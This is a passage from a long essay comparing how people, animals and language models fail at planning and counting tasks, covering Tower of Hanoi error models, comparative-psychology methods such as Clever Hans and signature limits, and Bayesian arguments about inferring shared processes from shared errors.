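where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $k$ depends on the model and the prompt. The full formula has a second adjustable number, for how many different ways the model can go wrong.

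The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Lost in Context* allow a rough comparison. The last two columns below show each formula's predictions with its single adjustable number set to match the result for eight discs.

| Discs | Measured accuracy | Independent slips | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 7 | 82% | 74% | 87% |
| 8 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 16% | 9% | 15% |
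| 12 | 2% | practically 0% | 4% |

Accumulating errors give the better fit, although this comparison covers only one model and one choice of curve. Raju and Netrapalli tested their full formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, and it fitted most of them well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt made the model follow a fixed method, the formula fitted.

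The same formula also fitted list reversal, one of the eight tasks, so the difficulties with reversed digits and the Tower of Hanoi may have the same source. That source resembles the interference Gong found in smaller models, where irrelevant letters affected the answer. In multiplication, Raju and Netrapalli improved accuracy by having the model label each digit to mark its place. With the labels, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without them. The labels make similar items easier to tell apart, which is also what one would try if interference were the cause.

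A good fit doesn't prove that attention is responsible, since other processes could produce a curve of the same shape. The number of discs may also matter separately from the number of moves. If models made their first mistake near move 40 of the eight-disc puzzle because of a constant rate of slips, that rate would be about 1.7% per move. At that rate, they would fail about two in five attempts at the five-disc puzzle, but they solve it almost every time.

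### A million moves without an error

If errors build up because the model's own earlier text gets in the way, removing that text should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for a 20-disc puzzle that takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, for every move. Each call gave the model a strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and both went into the next call.

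They also had the model vote. For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it discarded answers that were very long or wrongly formatted, since these were more often wrong. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and there is one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With an accuracy per move of $p = 0.999$ and a required lead of three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The system would finish all 20 discs about 99.9% of the time, whereas a single model with the same accuracy would have practically no chance. The system made no errors in the actual run. Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake, and one of the million moves took 18 rounds to decide.

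Meyerson and colleagues also measured how often several models got a single move wrong when given the correct position. This error rate hardly changed as the number of discs increased. So when a model writes out a whole solution, extra discs probably hurt it by making the position harder to track, not by making each decision harder. *LEAD* (2026) applies the same method to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and likewise describes it as a way to stop errors from building up in the context.

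The result is weak evidence about planning, because the prompt included the strategy. A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a simple rule that never requires looking ahead. On every other move, the player shifts the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction, and in between makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. Someone who follows this rule could solve a 20-disc puzzle without understanding how the solution works. Meyerson and colleagues say that they deliberately tested whether models can carry out clear instructions, not whether they can discover those instructions themselves.

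### Pen and paper, code and stored notes

A language model that writes out its moves has a complete record of them, but no record of where the discs are unless it also writes down the position. Otherwise, after 100 moves, it has to work out the position from the list. A person with a wooden puzzle can see the position on the pegs but may remember hardly any of the earlier moves. The position is much more useful than the list of moves for choosing the next move. The model in Apple's experiment was therefore closer to the students in Fansher and colleagues' study who worked in their heads, while the million-move system was closer to those who used the screen.

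Writing code helps a model even more. When Lawsen asked several of the models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, most attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. A person who had to write out 32,767 moves would probably write a program too, if they knew how. Shojaee and colleagues object that asking for a program tests the wrong thing. They write that a teacher who asks for an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method.

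This comparison fits a student who has not learned the method better than a model that states the algorithm correctly but makes a mistake applying it. Writing a correct program is good evidence that a model knows the algorithm, but no evidence that it could follow the algorithm for a thousand moves. For a puzzle this famous, the model may also have reproduced the program from its training data.

The tools available to a system also affect its scores on much newer tests. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal as well as plan. People can solve all of the games, while the best model at the time of release scored about 0.5%. In September 2026, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software the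 foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

Both scores come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference doesn't reflect progress in the model itself. It suggests that many of the failures under the standard conditions came from how the system handled its record of the game rather than from a fixed limit on how far it could plan. As with the programs that some models wrote for the Stroop task, whether these features should count depends on whether the aim is to compare models under equal conditions or to find out what the whole system can do.

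METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, uses another scale, based on how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's experiment, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' values by up to about 20%. By May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

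These horizons show that models can complete much longer tasks than they could in 2025, mostly in software, where they can run code and check the results. They don't measure how far ahead a model plans. A task can take a person eight hours because each step depends on foreseeing the next ten, or because it has a thousand easy steps. For example, a perfect eight-disc solution would take about half an hour at the students' pace on the screen, and nearly all of it would be routine.

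### Where and why each of them fails

People and the models of 2025 seem at first to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about the same number of discs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, saw Apple's results as strong evidence against them. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, he conceded that many people also go wrong with eight discs. He didn't think this excused the models, because people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes.

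The points at which people and models fail match less closely than they seem to. More than a third of the students who worked in their heads failed at five discs, which the reasoning models solved almost every time. The students could carry on after an illegal move, which would have ended a model's attempt, but they had only 15 minutes, which isn't enough for eight discs at the pace they worked on the screen. A small language model can solve 20 discs if it gets a separate call for each move. The failure point depends so much on these conditions that it would mean very little if people and models failed at the same number of discs.

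People and models both do better when something outside them keeps track of the discs, so losing track of the position seems to be a shared source of failure. The evidence suggests that their other weaknesses differ. People's errors on the four-disc puzzle clustered at the moves that need the most foresight, whereas models given a rule that removes the need for foresight still failed as the number of moves grew.

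The wrong moves can look different too. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt at seven discs by Qwen3-4B, a small model. It made 22 correct moves and then put the fifth-smallest disc on top of a smaller one. It kept making illegal moves, and at move 63 of a puzzle that needs 127, it reported that all the discs were in place. A person looking at the pegs could hardly make that mistake, although someone working in their head might. One attempt by a small model illustrates the difference but doesn't establish a typical error pattern. To compare the patterns properly, researchers would need to give people and models the same puzzle under the same conditions and record every wrong move.

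So in the planning failures measured so far, people and models fail at different points, and they fail for the same reason only when both lose track of the current state. The second premise may still be true of language models, but the Tower of Hanoi is poor evidence for it, because a solver can fail without reaching any limit on planning and can succeed without planning. The gem puzzles would be a better test. They are short enough to make slips unlikely, the whole grid stays in view, and the number of gems the solver has to plan ahead can increase from one to eight while everything else stays much the same.

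## How researchers infer mental processes from the failures of animals

Animals can't explain how they reach an answer, so psychologists who study them have dealt for more than a century with the same ambiguity that makes Tower of Hanoi scores hard to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem underdetermination, meaning that the same behaviour fits several accounts of the process behind it. Researchers try to address it by finding conditions where those accounts predict different failures.

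### A horse that seemed to count

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany who appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Mitchell retells the horse's story for AI researchers in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Observers at first suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away. In 1904 an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

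The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer and when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Neither should matter to a horse that is doing the sum. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that questioners' expressions changed slightly when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw the change. The questioners didn't know they were doing this, and Pfungst couldn't stop doing it even when he tried.

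Hans's failures under Pfungst's conditions showed which explanation was right. More correct answers would not have done so, because they fitted both explanations equally well.

Such disputes can last much longer. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill. A second puppet pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they varied the bouncing, the infants' choices depended on the bouncing, not the helping. The lead researcher on the original experiment replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows may have hidden the climber's goal from the infants. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment and found no significant preference for the helper.

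### Morgan's Canon

In the 1890s the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed *Morgan's Canon*, the rule that psychologists shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it adequately. Morgan had watched his terrier, Tony, learn to open a garden gate by trial and error, but the skill looked like insight to anyone who hadn't seen him learn it.

Buckner notes in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* that the "lower" processes usually include reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning. In associative learning, an animal learns to connect two things, such as a bell and food, or repeats an action because it led to a reward.

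Many philosophers now reject the Canon as a general rule. "Lower" has no settled meaning, since it can refer to perception rather than concepts, or to unconscious rather than conscious processing. Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either, because although one associative rule may be simpler than an understanding of other minds, a new rule for every experiment is not obviously simpler than a single account that explains them all. The Canon can also reinforce itself. Psychologists often favour associative learning because it is common among animals, but it may look more common than it is because they favour it whenever the evidence is unclear.

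Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, argue that Morgan based his Canon on evolution and that simplicity had little to do with it. He thought higher abilities evolved from lower ones and should therefore be rarer. This reason doesn't apply to language models, which have no evolutionary ancestors and don't acquire abilities in the order that animals did. For example, a model can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but lose track of the discs while solving the puzzle. For machines, the useful part of the Canon is the habit of looking for another explanation without presuming which one is right.

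### Crackers, apple slices and signature limits

*Signature limits* are distinctive boundaries on performance that researchers use to identify the same process across ages or species. Their use is the best precedent for inferring a shared process from a shared failure.

The standard example concerns two ways of keeping track of quantity. With *object files*, the mind opens a separate record for each object, and it can keep only three or four records open at once. With *analog magnitudes*, it represents a quantity approximately, as one might judge the length of a line. There is then no upper limit, but two quantities are harder to tell apart when their ratio is close to one. On a common version of this account, the chance of picking the larger of two quantities $a$ and $b$ is

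$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{w\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard normal curve below $x$, and $w$ measures how imprecise the representation is. Doubling both quantities leaves the result unchanged, so three against six should be exactly as easy as one against two.

Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002), in *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, tested this with infants aged 10 and 12 months. An experimenter put crackers one at a time into two containers too tall for the infant to see into, and the infant crawled to one of them. Each infant chose only once, so none could learn from earlier choices. The middle column below shows the formula's predictions for $w$ = 0.5, which makes it match the infants' result for one cracker against two.

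| Crackers | Predicted from ratio | Infants who chose the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 81% | 81% (26 of 32) |
| 2 or 3 | 71% | 81% (26 of 32) |
| 3 or 4 | 66% | 46% (13 of 28) |
| 2 or 4 | 81% | 50% (8 of 16) |
| 3 or 6 | 81% | 38% (6 of 16) |

The infants usually chose the container with more crackers when neither held more than three, but chose at random when one held more. The groups were small, but if 81% of infants preferred four crackers to two, 8 or fewer out of 16 would choose the four in only about one experiment in 200. The limit applies to each container separately, since infants succeeded with two against three, a total of five crackers.

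Feigenson and colleagues then checked other explanations. They tested whether infants cared about getting more than three crackers by placing the crackers in plain view on trays, and 13 of 16 chose six over three. To test whether longer events bored or confused the infants, the experimenter showed each cracker twice in a choice between one and two, and 12 of 16 still chose two.

In another test, one container held a single huge cracker and the other held two small ones, and 12 of 16 infants chose the huge one. When the total amounts were equal, they had no clear preference for two crackers over one. The infants seem to have compared the amount of food, but they could do so only when there were few enough pieces to track.

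Hauser, Carey and Hauser (2000), in *Spontaneous number representation in semi-free-ranging rhesus monkeys*, had used a similar design with over 200 monkeys and no training. Each monkey watched experimenters put apple slices into two boxes and then approached one. The monkeys chose the larger number with one against two, two against three and three against four. They failed with four against five, four against six, four against eight and even three against eight.

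Feigenson and Carey (2003) connect the infants' limit with a similar one in adults, who can track only about three moving objects at once. If infants, monkeys and adults all have a limit of three or four objects, they may all use object files. Feigenson and colleagues suggest that the small difference between infants and adult monkeys comes from age, not species.

### Why a sharp boundary is better evidence

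Nearly every process does worse as a task gets larger, so a general decline is to be expected whether or not two species share a process. Bayes' rule shows how much a finding $E$ should change the odds that they do:

$$\frac{P(\text{shared} \mid E)}{P(\text{different} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{shared})}{P(E \mid \text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{different})}.$$

Suppose the chance that both species get worse as the number of items rises is 95% if they share a process and 90% if they don't. Observing this decline multiplies the odds of a shared process by only about 1.06. Now suppose the chance that both species succeed with two items against three but fail with three against six is 60% with a shared process and 3% without one. Observing this pattern multiplies the odds by 20. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, the shared pattern of success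 and failure would be much stronger evidence than the decline.

Which choices infants fail matters more than the size of the limit. Two unrelated processes could easily both have a limit of three or four, because there aren't many small whole numbers. It is much stranger for an infant to choose two crackers over one but not four over one, yet Barner and colleagues (2008) report that most infants fail the second choice. Four against one has the easiest ratio of all, so an account based on general difficulty wrongly predicts that infants will do best on it.

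GPT-3.5's "capacity of three" on the N-back task was not a signature limit in this sense, because its performance declined gradually.

### Baboons without the boundary

Researchers dispute even the monkeys' limit of four. In *Inherently Analog Quantity Representations in Olive Baboons (Papio anubis)*, Barnard, Hughes and colleagues (2013) gave eight zoo baboons that had never been in a psychological experiment a choice between cups holding one to eight half-peanuts. On their first attempt at each pair, the baboons did better than chance when one number was below five and the other above it, which a limit of four should have prevented. Their accuracy fell from about 75% with the easiest ratios to 55% with the hardest, as the ratio account predicts.

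Barnard and colleagues also guarded against the Clever Hans effect. In a separate test with two of the baboons, two experimenters each filled one cup without knowing how much was in the other, so neither could give away the right answer. One baboon still chose correctly on 19 of its first 24 trials, and the other on 17.

The limit in the original experiment may not have been sharp either. Barnard and colleagues list three slices against five among the rhesus monkeys' successes, although five exceeds the supposed limit. Feigenson and colleagues omit this comparison from their summary. The US Office of Research Integrity also found in 2012 that Marc Hauser, a co-author of both food-choice papers, had committed misconduct in several other studies. Its findings didn't concern these two papers, but they make independent results more valuable.

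The experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflict. The baboons had practised choosing between one and two peanuts for an average of 54 trials, and on half the test trials they saw each set all at once. Rhesus monkeys have also succeeded at comparing small sets with large ones in a computer task, although those monkeys had long experience with number experiments. The same species may therefore have both ways of tracking quantity and use one or the other depending on the task, so a signature limit is evidence only about the process an animal used in a particular experiment.

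### Tests of planning in apes and ravens

Tests of animal planning show how relying on success can mislead researchers. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape take suitable or unsuitable tools before it left the room. An hour later the ape could return and use the tool if it had kept it. The apes saved suitable tools more often than expected by chance, even when they had to wait 14 hours. Mulcahy and Call concluded that planning for future needs isn't uniquely human.

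In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported a similar result with five ravens. The ravens learned to open a box with a stone tool and to trade a token for food. When the box or the trader was absent, they picked the useful object from a set of distractors and used it after 15 minutes, or after 17 hours in another test. They also tended to choose the tool over a smaller piece of food they could have eaten at once.

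Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both studies with a model of associative learning, and the simulated animals behaved much as the real ones had. In such a model, an object gains value when something valuable follows it. In simplified form, each experience changes an object's value $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(u + w' - w),$$

where $u$ is the value of any food that follows, $w'$ is the learned value of anything else that follows, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning.

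Suppose the food in the box is worth 8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The tool is worth 4 after one success, 6 after two, and 7 after three. A distractor that never led to food is worth 0, and a small piece of food might be worth 2. Offered all three, the simulated animal takes the tool. It doesn't need to think about the box coming back, so the length of the wait makes no difference as long as the learned values last.

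Lind found that the correct objects already had high values, and the distractors low ones, before the first tests. The simulations also reproduced the difference in results between the ravens and the apes, so that difference may reflect how researchers trained the animals rather than how well the animals plan. Lind's program passes the ravens' test without planning, since it never looks ahead. A machine's success on such a test would therefore be poor evidence of planning.

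A simulation can show that a process could produce the behaviour, but not that the ravens used it, and Lind's results leave open whether they also thought ahead. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf had already objected in 2017 that the ravens' training could explain their choices, and Osvath and Kabadayi replied that ravens do plan flexibly. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep an object and trade it for food after a considerable delay, but it notes that the apes may have picked the object simply because it had so often led to a reward.

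A better test varies which tool the animal will need. In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed New Caledonian crows one of two baited apparatuses, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the right tool for the apparatus they had seen, even though the tool for the other one had also been useful before. This can't be explained by the crows assigning each object a fixed value. A more elaborate associative account might explain it, if seeing an apparatus temporarily raised the value of its matching tool.

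Longer sequences of actions are also hard to interpret. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, gave seven crows tasks that required up to three tools in a row. They note that many researchers treat such behaviour as a sign of planning, although a range of processes could produce it. Some philosophers also doubt that associative learning and planning are mutually exclusive, since an animal might learn the links between events by association and then use them to plan.

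### Related and unrelated animals

When two species are related, their ancestry is evidence that they share mental processes. People and rhesus monkeys had a common ancestor roughly 25 to 30 million years ago, and both may have inherited the same process from it. In Bayes' rule, this raises the odds of a shared process before anyone runs an experiment. A finding that multiplies those odds by 20 makes a shared process about 95% likely if the odds started even, but only 50% likely if they started at 1 to 20.

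Researchers can test whether a shared mental process comes from common descent by looking at other related species. Baboons are more closely related to rhesus monkeys than people are, so if people and rhesus monkeys inherited object files from a common ancestor, baboons probably inherited them too. Yet the baboons chose by ratio. Common descent may explain why animals have a process without predicting when they will use it.

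Crows and apes are a harder case because their last common ancestor lived so long ago. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) found that ravens did about as well as great apes in both physical and social skills. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, although the raven's neurons are packed much more densely. Apes depend heavily on a layered cortex for complex behaviour, while crows use regions of the forebrain whose neurons form clusters.

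Their similar abilities may have converged because both have to find food that is hard to get at and deal with rivals in their group. However, the philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that convergence is harder to establish than common descent, because researchers have to know which problems the ancestors faced and which solutions were open to them. For most mental abilities, researchers know little about either.

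Crows and apes both inherited neurons, and probably the basic forms of associative learning, from their distant common ancestor. Their brains may also be more alike than they seem. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls run in a grid resembling the one in mammals' cortex. So crows and apes may have started with similar parts, even though their intelligence is a textbook case of convergence.

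If descent can't explain a similarity between two species, researchers have to rely more on detailed similarities in performance to argue that the species think alike. Crows and monkeys have separate memory limits for the left and right halves of what they see, which is a better reason to compare their processes than the fact that both can pass a tool test. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call *signature testing*. Researchers check whether an animal succeeds, and also look for errors, limits and biases that few candidate processes would produce.

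People and language models have even less in common than crows and apes do, and a model may have picked up a human habit from text. A shared process is therefore less likely from the start, so a human-like failure has to be more distinctive to be equally good evidence of one.

### Which methods carry over to machines

Researchers already give AI systems tests designed for animals. The Animal-AI Testbed recreates laboratory tasks in a virtual world, and its 2019 version had 300 tasks. Voudouris and others found that children aged 6 to 10 and AI systems did about equally well on its basic navigation tasks, but the children were better at keeping track of hidden objects and taking detours.

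An animal may fail such a test because of how the test is designed. Voudouris and colleagues describe experiments on dogs in which the experimenter hid a reward in a container, carried it out of sight to a new place, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, and other tests suggest that they do have this ability.

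Language models can fail at arithmetic for a similarly incidental reason. A model takes in a long number as several tokens. If a program splits 1234567 into groups of three from the left, the model gets 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 becomes 234 and 567. Digits with the same place value are then in different positions within their groups. Splitting both numbers from the right lines up the digits, and Voudouris and colleagues report that this greatly improves performance. Someone who saw only the errors from the first method might have concluded that the model couldn't add.

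Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for the habit of judging other systems against an inflated idea of human ability. Chimpanzees, for example, have taken tests from strangers behind plexiglass, while the children they were compared with sat on a caregiver's lap. Researchers who attribute the difference in scores to intelligence ignore how much the children's surroundings helped them.

Buckner's examples of AI date from 2019 or earlier, but the problem he describes remains. Critics often say that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Buckner replies that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. At 10 to 12 images a second, that is 6,000 to 7,200 views, and the brain may replay the experience many times during sleep. He suggests counting the episode as tens of thousands of examples. Counting it as one example is clearly wrong, but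 his figure is probably too generous, because successive views are nearly identical and the infant learns much less from them than from the same number of different toys.

In a well-known failure, a change to a photograph that no person would notice can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Voudouris and colleagues treat this as a modern case of Clever Hans, in which the network seemed to recognise objects but mostly relied on textures and patterns. Buckner disagrees, pointing out that the network has to choose a label from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that an image only looks a bit like a gibbon. When experimenters showed people meaningless images and made them choose from a list of labels, people could often guess the label the network had chosen. A fair comparison therefore gives people and the network the same choices. This makes the network's errors look less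 alien, but it doesn't show that the network sees as people do.

Mitchell uses research on animals and infants to derive six principles for testing AI. Under these principles, researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in other things, test rival explanations with controls, vary the test materials, investigate the process behind a score, distinguish competence from performance, and study errors and publish negative results.

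Mitchell's own work with Martha Lewis illustrates the use of varied materials. An earlier paper had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Lewis and Mitchell posed the same kind of problem in an alphabet with some letters rearranged. People did about as well as they had with the normal alphabet, but the GPT models did much worse. The models' ability was less general than the original scores had suggested.

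Mitchell cites research showing that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even when the task was otherwise equivalent. Because a language model learns by predicting likely text, this error pattern is a clue to how it produces answers, and a better clue than a low overall score would be.

Sunayana Rane and colleagues apply principles from animal research to language models using *transitive inference*, which means inferring from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that "A beats C". Psychologists test it in animals by rewarding them for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then offering B and D together for the first time. They avoid testing A or E because A always brought a reward during training and E never did, so an animal could choose correctly without any inference. B and D each brought a reward in one pair and none in the other.

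Even so, an animal may prefer B because it appeared alongside A, which was always rewarded, and some of A's value carried over. Choosing B over D therefore doesn't prove inference. Language models add a complication, because their training text contains many explicit orderings, such as sports rankings and lists of sizes. Researchers can reduce this problem by using invented names and changing the order from one test to the next.

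In some ways models are easier to study than animals. Feigenson and colleagues needed a new infant for every choice, because an infant might learn from an earlier choice. A researcher can start a language model afresh thousands of times, give it the same question with one detail changed, and then examine its internal numbers. But Pfungst could find out what Hans had seen by standing in front of him, whereas outside researchers don't know what was in the training data of many commercial models, so they often can't tell whether a test is new to the model.

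## Whether similar failures show similar processes

Psychologists who infer an animal's process from its failures first try to rule out other processes that would produce the same failures. Comparisons between people and machines often skip this step. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) put the reasoning behind such comparisons into formal logic to see where it goes wrong.

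### A conditional read backwards

Guest and Martin accept that if a model works as people do, its behaviour should match theirs. The mistake is to read this conditional backwards:

- If the model works as people do, its behaviour matches human behaviour.
- Its behaviour matches human behaviour.
- Therefore the model works as people do.

Concluding that two systems use similar processes because they fail in similar ways is what logicians call affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a pipe may have burst.

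Guest and Martin write about neural networks as models of the brain, and most of their examples are successes, such as a network whose activity correlates with brain scans. The same logic applies to matching failures.

They also point out that researchers apply this reasoning unevenly. Researchers count a match as evidence that a network resembles a brain, but when a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon, they tend to say that it needs different training rather than that it is unlike a brain. They don't treat a network's superhuman memory as evidence against the resemblance either. But if similar systems must behave alike, a mismatch should show that the network and the brain differ.

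In practice a mismatch isn't conclusive, because one process can fail at different points when it has different resources.

### Two clocks

Guest and Martin's main example is a pair of clocks that look identical and keep the same time, though one contains clockwork and the other a microchip. You can't learn what is inside one by opening the other. Philosophers call it *multiple realisability* when different processes or materials can carry out the same function.

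Two clocks can stop at the same time for different reasons. If both stop at noon, one may need winding and the other a new battery. You can't tell which is which from the hands, but you can try winding both and see which one starts.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) give an example from computing in *Beyond accuracy*. The programs Mergesort and Quicksort return the same sorted list for any input. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this on each part. Someone could still tell the programs apart by timing them, because a simple version of Quicksort becomes very slow when the list is already in order and Mergesort doesn't.

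Whether we can generalise from one case to another depends on what we already know about them. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. If we measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, we know it for every sample, because all samples of an element are alike. We learn much less about other waxes from melting one piece of wax, because waxes can be different mixtures. People are biologically similar enough that a memory test score means roughly the same thing for most of them. A language model doesn't share that biology, so its score may mean something else.

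The objection has a limit, because any two systems share a process if it is described abstractly enough. Guest and Martin note that deep neural networks and brains both perform nonlinear transformations of their input, which is true but explains nothing. A claim of a shared process has to be specific enough that it could be false, such as that people and models both find the right letter in the N-back task, but other letters then affect the answer.

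### The reply from probability

Few scientists would say that a shared process follows from shared behaviour with certainty. They usually mean that it is the best explanation. Guest and Martin grant that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and say that it works only if there are good explanations to choose from. The useful question is then how much more probable a match makes a shared process. Bayes' rule, given earlier in terms of odds, can also give this probability directly:

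$$P(\text{shared} \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{shared})\,P(\text{shared})}{P(E \mid \text{shared})\,P(\text{shared}) + P(E \mid \text{different})\,P(\text{different})}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before any test we put the probability that a person and a model share a process at 0.2.

| Finding | Chance if shared | Chance if different | Probability of a shared process afterwards |
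|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail a hard task | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| They don't both fail | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Same unusual error pattern | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Different error patterns | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The shared failure is very weak evidence of a shared process, because we expected it whether or not the processes were similar. The unusual error pattern is strong evidence, even though a shared process would produce it only 60% of the time, because different processes would produce it much less often.

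More shared failures of the first kind don't help much. Ten would raise the probability to about 0.45 if each were independent evidence. They rarely are, because a model that fails one long memory test is likely to fail the next for the same reason.

The calculation also corrects the unevenness that Guest and Martin describe. If finding the error pattern would raise the probability of a shared process, not finding it must lower that probability. Before the test, the chance of finding the pattern is 0.16. The probability of a shared process would rise to 0.75 if the pattern were found and fall to 0.095 if it were not, and the weighted average, 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.095, equals the starting probability of 0.2. A researcher who counts a match in favour of a shared process but ignores a mismatch will, on average, overestimate that probability.

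The 0.05 is hard to justify. To estimate how often a different process would produce the same errors, we need to know what the other processes are, and for language models this is often unclear. The most obvious alternative is imitation. If a model could have picked up the error pattern from human text, we might expect the pattern 40% of the time even without a shared process, and finding it would raise the probability of a shared process only to 0.27.

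### The rule that behaviour is no evidence

Some critics of AI research would reject the calculation outright because people are quick to see minds in machines. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot that some users treated as if it understood them. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) finds a rule against this tendency in the work of Emily Bender, Alexander Koller and Gary Marcus. Under this rule, a behavioural test is no evidence that a machine has a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. On Rushing's reading, Bender and Koller would require the machine's words to be connected to things in the world, and Marcus would require the machine to have the right kind of symbolic representations.

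Rushing shows that this rule has a strange consequence. Let $H$ mean that a system has the ability, $E$ that it passes the test and $A$ that it has the theoretical feature. The rule says that passing makes no difference by itself, so $P(H \mid E) = P(H)$. Its defenders also believe that passing is good evidence in a system with the feature, that failing is evidence against the ability in a system without it, and that the feature makes a pass more convincing. From these assumptions Rushing proves that

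$$P(A \mid \text{fails}) > P(A \mid \text{passes}).$$

An example makes this easier to see. Suppose these are the chances that a system understands language:

| | Has the feature | Lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 90% | 30% |
| Fails the test | 60% | 10% |

Passing raises the chance of understanding in both columns, yet the rule requires it to make no difference overall, which is possible only if the feature is rarer among the systems that pass. If 25% of those that pass have it and 70% of those that fail do, the overall chance of understanding is 45% in both groups. We would then have to consider a rubbish bin more likely to have the feature after it failed to answer a question, and a student less likely to have it after answering well. Rushing concludes that we should drop the rule.

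He also considers a milder rule, on which behaviour is very weak evidence. He argues that it leads either to the same absurdity in most cases or to the belief that sophisticated behaviour is common. This part of his argument is less convincing. Suppose the feature is rare, found in 2% of systems that pass and 1% of those that fail. Among systems with the feature, passing raises the chance of understanding from 60% to 90%. Among those without it, passing raises the chance from 1% to 2%. Overall, systems that pass are then only about two percentage points more likely to understand than those that fail, but passing still makes the feature more likely. Someone could therefore hold the milder rule without absurdity, even if only half of all systems passed.

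The milder rule is therefore reasonable for a test that many processes would pass, but it doesn't justify treating all behaviour as weak evidence. The shared failure in the first table was weak evidence, but the shared error pattern, which was also behaviour, was strong evidence. Rushing himself recommends using our best theories of how the behaviour comes about to weigh each result, and revising those theories when a machine does something they didn't predict.

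### Measuring whether errors fall on the same items

To use error patterns as evidence, researchers need a way to measure how well they match. Geirhos and colleagues propose *error consistency*, which compares how often two systems agree with how often they would agree by chance. They agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

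$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

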